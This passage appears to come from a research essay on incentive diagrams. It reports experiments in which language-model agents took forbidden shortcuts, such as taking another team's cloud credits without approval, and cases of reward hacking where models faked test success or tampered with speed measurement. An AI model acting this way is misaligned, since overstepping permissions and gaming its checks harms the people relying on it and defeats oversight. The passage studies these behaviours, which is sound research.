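Another improvement is to vary only how useful the unwanted action is. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) did this in *Instrumental Choices* with ten language models that worked through a computer terminal. Each of their seven tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a cloud service is about to slow down because a team has run short of credits. The official procedure is to scale the service back and request an extension, and the shortcut is to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

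Every model did every task three times in each of eight versions, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program then checked the state of the files and services to see whether the model had used the shortcut. Models used it in 86 runs (5.1%), including two that the researchers classified by hand. Of the four versions that matter most here, two permitted the shortcut, and their counts are calculated from the percentage differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

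| Version | Shortcut permitted | Shortcut useful | Official procedure works | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | Yes | Yes | 4 of 210 |
| Permitted and useful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 17 of 210 |
| Permitted but useless | Yes | No | Yes | 1 of 210 |
| Official procedure blocked | No | Yes | No | 37 of 210 |

The comparison between the two versions that permit the shortcut is the most relevant to incentive diagrams. Making the shortcut useless removes the arrow from the shortcut to task success but leaves the permission in place. Use of the shortcut fell by 7.6 percentage points, almost to zero. If the models had taken it only because they were allowed to, the two counts should have been similar.

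The researchers wrote these tasks themselves but did not train the models on them, so nobody could have calculated the result from the code and a convergence theorem. The experiment therefore avoids the circularity that a gridworld experiment can have. Two of the ten models took no shortcuts in any version of the tasks.

Telling models that success was critical made no difference, and adding existential stakes on top changed the rate by only half a percentage point. A little arithmetic makes this less surprising. Let V be the value of completing the task, c the cost of breaking a rule, and p the probability of success by each route. The shortcut is worth taking if

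$$(p_{\text{shortcut}} - p_{\text{official}})\,V > c$$

When the official procedure was open, models completed 98.9% of the tasks, so the difference in brackets was usually close to zero and multiplying V by ten would hardly matter. When the procedure was blocked, the difference could be large, and use of the shortcut rose by 15.7 points. Permission lowers c, and use of the shortcut also rose when models had permission. This explanation came after the results, so testing it would require new tasks.

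The evidence is also narrow. Two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases, and three of the seven tasks produced 73. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warn that the effect of blocking the official procedure depends on how their tasks work, and that the behaviour does not by itself confirm the thesis of instrumental convergence. That thesis holds that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources or staying switched on. The models' training objectives are not public in any detail, so an incentive diagram of the experiment has to assume that the model is trying to achieve the task in the prompt.

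A follow-up with the two Gemini models tested some remedies. With the official procedure blocked, they took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs on the three tasks where it had been most common. A reminder of the policy lowered this to 4 of 18, and so did stating the limits in the prompt. Giving the models an approved way to report that they were stuck had the same effect, although the shortcut remained just as effective for the original task. Differences in usefulness therefore only partly explain the models' behavior.

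The same design would suit trained agents in small worlds. In the two-step job, an experimenter could keep the rewiring option unchanged and train separate agents on displays that read 0, 1, 1.5, 3 and 10 after rewiring. The analysis predicts that agents will work in the first three cases and rewire in the last two. A single comparison between "incentive" and "no incentive" can match the prediction for many reasons, but far fewer would produce a switch between 1.5 and 3. Metoyer's series of prices for the reset is the closest example in the table.

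### Tampering outside purpose-built tests

Tampering also occurs in systems that nobody designed around an incentive diagram. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model on coding environments from the company's own production training. The model learned to cheat the tests, for instance by making a program exit and report success before any test could fail. The researchers had chosen environments they knew to be exploitable and had told the model about ways to exploit them, so the cheating was not entirely spontaneous. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), from the AI evaluation organization METR, reports tampering that METR did not set out to produce. In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to make a program run faster and instead tampered with the way its speed was measured. These cases are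 good evidence that an agent's actions can affect the process that scores it in working systems, which no gridworld can show. They are weaker evidence that incentive diagrams can predict when agents will tamper, because they did not test a diagram drawn in advance. A proper test would also need matching runs in which tampering gained the model nothing.
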